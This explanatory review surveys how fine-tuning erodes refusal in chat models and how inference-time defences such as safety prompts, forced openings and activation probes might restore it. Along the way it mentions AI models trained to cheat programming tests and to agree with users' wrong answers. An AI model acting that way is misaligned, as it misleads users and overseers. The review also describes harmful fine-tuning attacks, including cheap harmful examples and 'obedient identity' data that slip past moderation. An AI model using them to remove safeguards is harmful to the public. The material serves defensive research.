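# Restoring refusal at inference time in fine-tuned language models: methods, evidence and limits

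## What goes wrong when a safe model is fine-tuned, and who can act on it afterwards?

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as planning a violent crime. Other developers often train these models further on their own data, to make them good at one job or give them a certain style. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The model before fine-tuning is called the aligned base model, and the result is the fine-tuned model. Inference-time recovery is a family of methods for restoring refusal while the fine-tuned model is running, without retraining it or changing its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Some of these methods add text to the prompt or set the first words of the answer. Others adjust the model's word probabilities or internal states,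 or use a detector to decide when it should refuse.

### How a model writes an answer, and how training changes it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, giving a token i with logit zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token from this distribution, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 rounds.

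A model generates each token from the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "I can't help with that" will probably continue as a refusal. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) gives one possible reason why refusal is fragile: it may depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, so a small change there can undo it.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, to produce the logits. At each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. These vectors are called activations. In a chat model, the input is the user's request followed by a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that the model computes the first token of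 its answer at the last of these template tokens. Several recovery methods act at this position.

A model trained only to predict text has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards by training the model on demonstrations of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This raises the probability that the first tokens of its response to a harmful request will begin a refusal.

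Fine-tuning uses the same machinery on new data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the aligned weights θ that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the developer wants. The sum runs over the new examples only. Unless the developer includes refusals among them, no term rewards the model for keeping the refusals it already had.

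Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company's hosted service uses LoRA.

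### Two ways for refusal to go wrong

Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, it began a numbered plan for the robbery. A version with the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still refused.

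The harmful response rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a model that gives 30 harmful answers to 100 such requests has a rate of 30%. Many papers call it the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of answers a judge labels unsafe by the number of requests. The judge is normally another language model. Papers differ in which answers they count. Qi and colleagues count only answers with the worst score on a five-point scale, while Cao and colleagues count every answer that complies, and put lectures and incoherent text in separate categories. Rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

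The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop because of the word "kill". A model that refused everything would score 0% on harmful responses but be useless, so a recovery method should be tested for both harmful responses and over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that a model can refuse harmless prompts while still complying with harmful ones. Llama models leaned towards over-refusal, and DeepSeek and Qwen models towards harmful compliance.

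### Three kinds of training data that weaken refusal

Harmful fine-tuning means any fine-tuning that weakens refusal, on purpose or by accident. Qi and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstrations in October 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. They then tested both models on 330 harmful requests drawn from the lists of forbidden uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

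Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on openly harmful data, which paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Ten pairs were enough to weaken the models' refusals. This cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and required only five weight updates for Llama-2. The researchers saw this as a sign that the original safety training had changed the models only superficially.

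A company can screen uploads for harmful text, so the team also wrote ten examples with no harmful content. These gave the model a new identity whose first duty is obedience, and showed it carrying out harmless instructions. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The test requests addressed the model by its new identity, so the resulting rates of harmful answers don't describe ordinary use. But the identity prompt alone doesn't explain those rates, because the original models had a rate of 0% under the same prompt.

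The third kind is ordinary data, used without bad intent. Qi and colleagues trained both models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on each of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The damage was smaller but appeared in every case.

| Training data | Harmful response rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful response rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
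| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 new-identity examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Those models are now old, but the problem with ordinary data has persisted. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported on 138 versions of eight newer chat models (8 to 32 billion parameters), all fine-tuned on harmless data. The harmful response rate had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

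The result depends heavily on the data, and 90 of the 138 runs used general instruction data, so the 61% isn't the chance that a given customer's fine-tune goes wrong. Across the seven models in the main LoRA experiment, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Narrow task data (school mathematics and medical exam questions) mostly left refusal unchanged, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. All 18 full fine-tuning runs weakened refusal, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

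*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for measuring and repairing this damage, reports a similar pattern in smaller models. Of 16 versions trained with LoRA on harmless data, 15 refused less than before. Training on code lowered the average refusal rate by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 in another. Cao and colleagues found that repeat runs of one model on one dataset, with different random seeds, differed by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't infer the damage from the kind of data and has to test each version.

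Testing a fine-tuned model only on its intended task won't reveal that it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Seth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

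### Who can install a defence, and who can take it out

An inference-time defence is extra code or text around a model, so it works only if the person running the model wants to use it.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads data, and the company trains the model and serves it from its own machines. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the customer controls only the data. In practice customers may control a little more. Microsoft, for example, lets them set the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. But the company keeps the weights, and a model fine-tuned for Microsoft's serverless service can't be downloaded. The company can therefore install any defence, including one that reads or changes activations, and the customer can't remove it.

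Some companies already check fine-tuned models before serving them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes screening the training data and then testing the finished model in simulated conversations. If harmful answers exceed a threshold that customers can't change, Microsoft blocks deployment. Companies have their own reason to run these checks. Huang and colleagues describe how a customer could expose a company to legal claims by deliberately uploading harmful data and then collecting the harmful answers from the company's own servers.

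The customer of a hosted service has far fewer options. It can write a system prompt or run its own filter on inputs and outputs, but it can't access the model's activations. Microsoft also tells customers to keep the system prompt they used in training, because the model might not perform as expected with a different one.

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. Under its timetable, existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers Google's own.

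A developer who fine-tunes an open model and runs it on its own servers is in a stronger position. It can install every kind of defence and switch it off, while the product's users can do neither. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in the tuned version and not in the original release. Control can also be split. With AWS's Custom Model Import, Amazon runs a model that a developer has customised elsewhere. Amazon then controls inference, but the developer may still have a copy of the weights.

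Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can run it without the defence, because the repair, as Seth and colleagues put it, exists only while the wrapped model is serving. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Qi and colleagues' results support this as far as damaging the model is concerned. But a company that serves a damaged model can still put a defence in front of it, which it can't do for a copy on someone else's computer. Inference-time recovery can therefore protect the public from a careless developer's fine-tune, or a hosting company from a malicious customer, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from getting harmful answers.

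### Why act at inference?

A model's refusals can be defended at four stages. Before fine-tuning, the company that aligns the base model can try to make its refusals harder to remove. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can add safety examples or limit how far the weights move. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them. After fine-tuning, someone with the weights can edit them, for example by merging them with an aligned model's weights. At inference, the operator can intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights.

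A defence applied at inference time, outside the weights, often appeals to a deployer because the training run is over and, if the model was downloaded from the internet, someone else did the training. The deployer can still edit the weights, but has usually tested this exact version on its task, and edits can damage it. Seth and colleagues report that one full-strength repair left a clinical model scoring 20.7% on medical questions. If a defence outside the weights causes problems, the deployer can switch it off, leaving the tested model unchanged.

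A hosting company may serve a separate version of a model for each customer, and Huang and colleagues consider it too expensive to repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning request. One general filter in front of all the versions would be the cheapest option, but Aliev and colleagues object that it may miss failures peculiar to one version, such as harmful answers triggered by a format the model learned for its task. They want a defence that is fitted to each version but cheap to set up. Theirs requires only running a small set of prompts through the model, with no further training for each version.

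## What does fine-tuning damage inside the model, and what survives?

A model refuses a harmful request in three steps. First, its activations must differ between harmful and harmless requests, so that later layers can treat them differently. Then that difference must raise the probability of an opening such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". Finally, the model must complete the refusal without drifting into harmful content. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, used this division to find out which steps fine-tuning breaks. The choice of defence depends on the broken step, because forcing the opening words would help a model that fails at the second step but not one that starts to refuse and then gives the harmful answer anyway.

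### Two fine-tunes, equally harmful but damaged differently

Leong and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on only ten examples each, one on openly harmful examples and the other on the new-identity examples from the 2023 experiments. GPT-4 rated the original model's answers near 1 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, and those of both fine-tuned versions at about 4.5.

To test the first step, Leong and colleagues built a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They averaged the aligned model's activations at the last input token over a set of harmful instructions, then subtracted the same average for harmless ones to get a direction. The further an activation lies along this direction, the more harmful the probe rates the request. They then used the same direction on the two fine-tuned versions. In the aligned model, the probe worked well from about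 the 14th of 32 layers onwards, and its performance was almost the same in the new-identity version. In the version trained on harmful answers, it worked in the middle layers but got much worse beyond layer 19. They concluded that harmful examples disrupt the signal on its way to the output and that identity examples do not.

For the second step, they compared the logits of the first answer token before and after fine-tuning. The logit of "Sorry" fell by an average of 10.3 in the version trained on harmful answers and 5.1 in the new-identity version. Because softmax exponentiates logits, these drops cut the odds of "Sorry", relative to a token with an unchanged logit, by factors of roughly 30,000 and 160. The logits of compliant openings rose. In the version trained on harmful answers, the logit of "1", which often starts a numbered list, rose by 12.9. The last layer's feed-forward block,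 which processes each token's vector separately, contributed most to these shifts. It mostly raised the logits of compliant openings and lowered those of refusals much less.

In the third step, the team cut off the aligned model's refusals after a set number of tokens and had the fine-tuned versions continue them. Even when given 50 tokens of refusal, they produced unsafe text about half as often as they did with no refusal to continue. The new-identity version was the worse of the two at finishing refusals, even though its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

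### A ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Later studies mostly train their probes by logistic regression. Such a probe computes a score w·h + b from the activation vector h, using weights w and a constant b learned in training. It flags the request as harmful if the score is above zero. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the probe's yes-or-no decisions have become useless.

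Suppose that fine-tuning lowers every score by 5:

| Request | Score in the aligned model | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful A | 4 | −1 |
| Harmful B | 3 | −2 |
| Harmful C | 1 | −4 |
| Harmless D | 2 | −3 |
| Harmless E | −2 | −7 |
| Harmless F | −3 | −8 |

The three harmful and three harmless requests form nine harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful request scores higher in eight of them both before and after fine-tuning, so the AUROC stays at 0.89. In the aligned model, a threshold of zero classifies five of the six requests correctly. After fine-tuning, every score is negative, so the probe flags nothing and classifies only the three harmless requests correctly. Moving the threshold to −2.5, just above the highest harmless score, restores the result to five out of six. Finding this threshold requires only harmless requests.

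Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found much the same thing in real models. They fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples. At 100 examples, refusal fell from above 90% to 6% or less in all six. They had trained probes at four depths in each aligned model before the attack, and they applied these unchanged to the damaged versions. With three training runs per model, this gave 72 measurements. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but their original threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. The further the probe scores had moved, the less accurate the threshold was (rank correlation −0.80).

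Lee and colleagues then reset the thresholds on four of the models, aiming to flag 5% of 100 harmless prompts. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97%, on a test set where calling everything harmless would score 33%. Shallower layers did better in some models. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, accuracy was 96% to 97% at layer 9 and 63% to 70% at layer 24. Resetting made some thresholds worse, including four of the twelve on Llama-3.1-8B.

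Those probes had seen the test prompts during their original training. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for training, calibration and testing, recalibration raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 60% to 71%. A detector at this level would still make many mistakes. Recalibration lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points on a version fine-tuned on harmless data, so a new threshold isn't always an improvement.

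### How much of the surviving signal comes from safety training?

Most of the ability to separate the prompts comes from pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text, so a high AUROC does not by itself show that safety training has survived. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three models that had been pretrained but never aligned. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 on the models' aligned counterparts. Alignment therefore adds only about 0.03 to 0.04.

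A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompts, and no activations, reached an AUROC of about 0.84. The frozen probes beat that figure in 67 of the 72 cases, so they pick up more than vocabulary, but an AUROC of 0.9 is only about 0.06 higher than the words alone achieve.

This is partly good news for a defence. If pretraining created the distinction, a fine-tune can remove the habit of refusing without removing the distinction. But the distinction alone doesn't produce refusals, since the never-aligned models had it too.

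### The signal at the request and the signal before the answer

The results also depend on which token's activations the probe uses. Lee and colleagues used the last input token, which in a chat model belongs to the template. Cao and colleagues trained probes at that token and at the last token of the user's request, then applied them unchanged to their 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the request's last token, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, and the original threshold missed at most 3% of harmful requests. At the last template token, the probes still ranked requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened.

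The scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were, unlike in the example above, where all the scores shifted equally. Cao and colleagues put the scores on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 its average for harmful ones. At the last template token, the harmful requests that weakened models went on to answer had a median score of 0.39, and those they still refused had a median of 0.62. The bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after training on school mathematics. Across all 138 versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this token (a rank correlation of −0.87).

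This fits earlier work on aligned models by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in activation space. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing whether the model classified the instruction as harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. The results of Cao and colleagues extend this to harmless training data, where the signal at the request survives but the one just before the answer weakens along with refusal.

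The near-perfect scores at the request may be inflated, because Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, AUROC in the aligned models was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it to produce its answer. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

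### Has the signal gone, or has it moved?

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models that can write code on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes in their late layers still had AUCs above 0.97. This seems to contradict Leong and colleagues, whose probe failed in the upper layers after training on harmful answers.

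The results probably differ because the probes were trained differently. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and showed that some direction in the late layers still separates the requests. Leong and colleagues reused a probe from the aligned model and found that the old direction no longer worked well. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning rotates the direction, and Tian and colleagues measured an average rotation of 54.4 degrees across five models. At that angle, a vector's component along the old direction is only about 58% of its length (the cosine of 54.4 degrees), so a transferred probe would pick up a weaker signal even if nothing had been lost.

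Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on the same models, which let them separate the two effects. In the versions whose refusals had weakened, the transferred probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation at the last template token, while a retrained probe kept 67%. Roughly half of the apparent loss was therefore a change in how the activations carry the information, and the rest was a real loss of separation that retraining didn't recover. These models were fine-tuned on harmless data, so the split could be different after a harmful fine-tune like the one in Leong and colleagues' experiment.

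The transferred probe is the more relevant test for a deployer because it takes no extra work, whereas retraining a probe needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts and a new training run for every fine-tuned version. However, the transferred probe's performance depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the activations.

### Copying activations from the aligned model

Activation patching can test whether the later parts of a damaged model are still able to refuse, which probes can't show. It copies activations from one model into another while the second model runs. Lee and colleagues gave the aligned and fine-tuned models the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations for every prompt token with the aligned model's. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then computed the next token. The researchers added this token to both models' text and repeated the copying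 for each new token of the answer.

When Lee and colleagues copied activations at progressively later layers, refusal returned abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, copying at layer 12 of 32 gave refusal rates of 0% to 5%, and copying at layer 15 gave 77% to 91%. They define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reaches half its maximum. It averaged between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Copying activations from a harmless prompt produced almost no refusals, so the effect came from the content of the copied activations rather than the disturbance itself.

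The experiment shows that the upper layers can still produce a refusal if the layers below supply the right activations, even though fine-tuning changed the upper layers too. It doesn't show that the damage sits at the transition depth, because the copy replaces everything the lower layers have computed and can't isolate the part that matters. When Lee and colleagues froze all the layers up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning, refusal still fell to 4% or less, and on Llama the transition moved up to layer 27 or 28.

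A single direction also doesn't always account for the recovery. For each layer, Lee and colleagues collected the differences between the two models' activations across prompts, then added back only the strongest direction in those differences. In OLMo-2-13B, this restored 89% to 100% of the refusals that the full copy had restored, but in Llama-3.1-8B only 0% to 39%, depending on the run and the layer.

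*When Safety Routing Breaks* places the damage much later. Its researchers compared a safety-trained model with the same model after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into logits, to see which first words of a response scored highest at each layer. After fine-tuning, the logits for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. In 2024, Leong and colleagues had similarly found that gains for compliant openings overwhelmed the refusal signal from lower layers.

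The researchers then copied activations only at the position where the model computes its first answer token. They measured the refusal margin, the highest refusal logit minus the highest compliance logit. Copying at deeper layers restored more of the aligned model's margin, and copying at the final layer restored 96.9% of it. They concluded that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

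That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits follow the final layer, so copying the aligned model's activations there nearly reproduces its prediction. This would give a figure near 100% for almost any kind of damage. The weaker effect at earlier layers is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and colleagues' mid-depth transition. When only one position is copied, the later layers still use damaged activations from the rest of the prompt, which Lee and colleagues also replaced. The two studies also used different training data and measures of recovery. Together they suggest that refusal fails somewhere between the middle layers and the output, but they don't identify a single layer.

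### Why the first few tokens matter so much

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone, while leaving the rest as likely as before once that token has been generated. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current safety training largely does this.

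One study compared aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their unaligned base models. At each token position in harmful answers, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. The divergence is zero when the models agree and grows as they differ. It was far higher at the first few tokens than later on.

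Starting the answer with a refusal also made the never-aligned models look safe. Llama-2-7B without alignment gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but this dropped to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text contains plenty of refusals, and these rarely turn into compliance halfway through, so a model can learn to complete them without safety training. Conversely, aligned Llama-2 went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place.

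Fine-tuning has its largest effect at these same positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and 87.9% after six. The early tokens had the largest training errors, so they received the strongest corrections, and their probabilities changed the most. When the researchers penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens during training, the final harmful response rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training.

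Training on harmful answers also seems to make models less likely to finish a refusal they have begun. The never-aligned models nearly always finished such refusals, but Leong and colleagues' fine-tuned models often didn't. Tian and colleagues found the same failure in a coding model fine-tuned on cybersecurity attacks. They sorted 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. Of the 32 requests where this probability was above 90%, 22 still led to harmful content after the refusal opening. Both experiments used data meant to remove refusals, so they don't show whether harmless training data have the same effect.

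### What a defence can build on

The separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token is the most durable signal in these studies, and a detector can use it to decide when the system should refuse. Separate code can then issue the refusal, so the detector doesn't rely on the damaged link between the model's activations and the opening words of its response. The threshold is hard to set. On requests from new sources, the aligned model's original threshold at this token caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests, although it flagged 1% to 6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. An operator can recalibrate on harmless prompts, which are easy to collect, but needs harmful prompts to test the new threshold.

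The signal at the last template token is less suitable for a detector, because it weakens along with refusal. In the aligned models, it also flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless requests written to look harmful. But its decline can serve as a warning. Cao and colleagues could use it to rank the fine-tuned versions of one model by how much refusal they had lost, without generating any answers. The signal's level differs between models, so it can't replace measuring the harmful response rate.

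The patching results are somewhat encouraging for methods that adjust activations, since the upper layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input. But Lee and colleagues copied complete activations from an aligned model running on the same text, which contain far more information than a fixed vector. Leong and colleagues also warn that the upper layers of a damaged model tend to override signals from lower layers, so an adjustment in the middle layers may fade before it reaches the output.

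Because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens, the simplest remedy may be to supply those tokens, either as fixed text or from a second model that is still aligned. This should work best when fine-tuning has damaged only the model's ability to start a refusal. If the model has also lost the ability to finish one, the defence has to keep acting after the first words or stop the answer altogether.

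## Can a safety prompt or a forced opening bring refusal back?

The two simplest recovery methods only add text. A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but refuse harmful requests. It comes before the user's message, so it can affect everything the model computes afterwards. A forced opening comes after the user's message. The software writes the first words of the answer, usually the start of a refusal, and the model continues from there. Customers of a hosted service can normally add a safety prompt, but they can force the opening only if the company's interface allows it.

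### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that putting a safety prompt in every training example and keeping it when serving the model can backfire. They proposed "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" instead, in which developers fine-tune the model without a safety prompt and add one when it goes into service.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K mathematics problems, with or without the safety prompt Meta recommended for Llama 2. They tested the resulting models on 400 direct harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score on a five-point scale. Figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

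| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt when serving | Harmful response rate | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes (Pure Tuning, Safe Testing) | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and serving produced a more harmful model than never using it. Adding the prompt only when serving brought the rate of harmful responses close to that of the original model, but lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points.

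The other experiments mostly gave similar results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, also trained on GSM8K, the harmful response rate was 27.0% with the safety prompt in both training and serving and 4.5% with it only in serving, while accuracy barely changed (73.1% and 72.4%). In a single run on OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions, Llama-2's rates were 21.5% and 2.5%, in the same order. Training on medical consultations did little damage to refusal, and the rates were 3.75% and 1.5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct followed the same pattern.

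Lyu and colleagues also compared the method with adding safety examples to the training data. They added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to GSM8K, which cut the harmful response rate on similar requests to 2.5% or less when training and serving used the same prompt. They then wrote 100 requests that start like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a harmful social media post. A model trained on the safety examples, with the safety prompt in both training and serving, still gave harmful responses to 12% of these. With Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, the rate was 5% without safety examples and 4% with them. A prompt may therefore cover kinds of request that the safety examples missed, though this test used only one kind of harmful post.

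### Why might an unfamiliar prompt work better?

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning ties the new behaviour to the format of the training examples. A model trained on thousands of helpful answers becomes more likely to comply, especially with requests in that format. If the training examples included the safety prompt, the model has learned to comply when the prompt is present. Otherwise, the prompt's original link to refusal may have survived.

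The table offers some support for this. Removing the safety prompt from a model trained with it lowered the harmful response rate from 18.1% to 6.8%, which would be strange if the prompt still worked as intended. But a mismatch isn't enough by itself, because the content of the new prompt matters too. When Lyu and colleagues trained with a plain chat format and served the model with the Alpaca format, which has no safety instructions, the rate rose from 11.0% to 20.5%. They also could not repair a model trained with one safety prompt by serving it with a different one, as harmful answers remained noticeably more common than under Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. They say their understanding of the method is quite limited.

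Half of the method takes place during training, so it isn't available to someone who downloads a model that another developer fine-tuned with a safety prompt. It also conflicts with Microsoft's advice to keep using the system prompt from training. The 3.5-point drop in accuracy shows that the concern about performance is justified.

### What later experiments found

Safety prompts have done worse on models with heavier damage than those of Lyu and colleagues, who used harmless training data. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) tested a one-line addition to the system prompt, which forbade the model to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. In the two prompt formats with the most harmful answers, the harmful response rate fell only from 64.4% to 59.2% and from 79.8% to 72.1%. Mixing rewritten safety examples into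 the training data kept the rate at 0.19% or below. However, the added line was much narrower than Meta's safety prompt, so this is a weak test of safety prompts in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used Pure Tuning, Safe Testing as a baseline for a method that does almost the reverse. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leaves it out when the model is used. The idea is that the model won't learn to behave badly unprompted if the training prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour. They tested both methods on models learning to cheat on programming tests, agree with users' wrong answers, rely on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews or write abusive replies. Inoculation did better in all four settings, although a few of the inoculation instructions failed. With Pure Tuning,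 Safe Testing, the best of seven safety instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

None of those settings tests refusal. Their training data also demonstrated the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas loss of refusal after training on mathematics is a side effect of data that contain no harmful answers. The results therefore cast doubt on whether a safety prompt can undo behaviour the data explicitly taught, but they don't contradict the 2024 findings.

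A low harmful response rate under one prompt also doesn't show that the underlying damage is gone. In the 2024 experiments, one model gave harmful answers to 1.1% of requests with the safety prompt and 11.0% without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with inoculation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious assistant, and the models still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. The same prompts didn't cause misbehavior in the original model or in one trained on secure code. A deployer who relies on a safety prompt should therefore test the model with every system prompt it will use.

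People who download an open model may leave out the safety prompt, so *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used one during training and removed it for testing. In one training run, this reduced unsafe responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Using the prompt in training suited the goal of making the model safer, because the training rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the prompt made the model produce more refusals to reward. The training changed the model's weights, so the improvement remains without the prompt.

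### A safety prompt on a model that never learned to refuse

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a safety prompt and a forced opening as baselines for AlignBeam, a method in which a second, aligned model steers the first words of the answer. They report that the safety prompt lowered the refusal rate from 16.9% to 14.3% on 687 harmful requests from the standard test sets HarmBench and AdvBench. They cite this as evidence that system prompts are not a reliable fix for models fine-tuned for a specialised field.

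But this test used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had pretrained but not yet trained to refuse. Lyu and colleagues instead started with chat models that refused nearly all the test requests when given a safety prompt, and then fine-tuned them on harmless data. A safety prompt can restore refusal that fine-tuning has weakened, but a base model has hardly any refusal behavior to restore. It may treat the safety prompt as more text to continue. The two results are therefore compatible, and the newer one is only weak evidence about fine-tuned chat models.

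The table gives the share of answers in which Chawla and colleagues found at least one of 22 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

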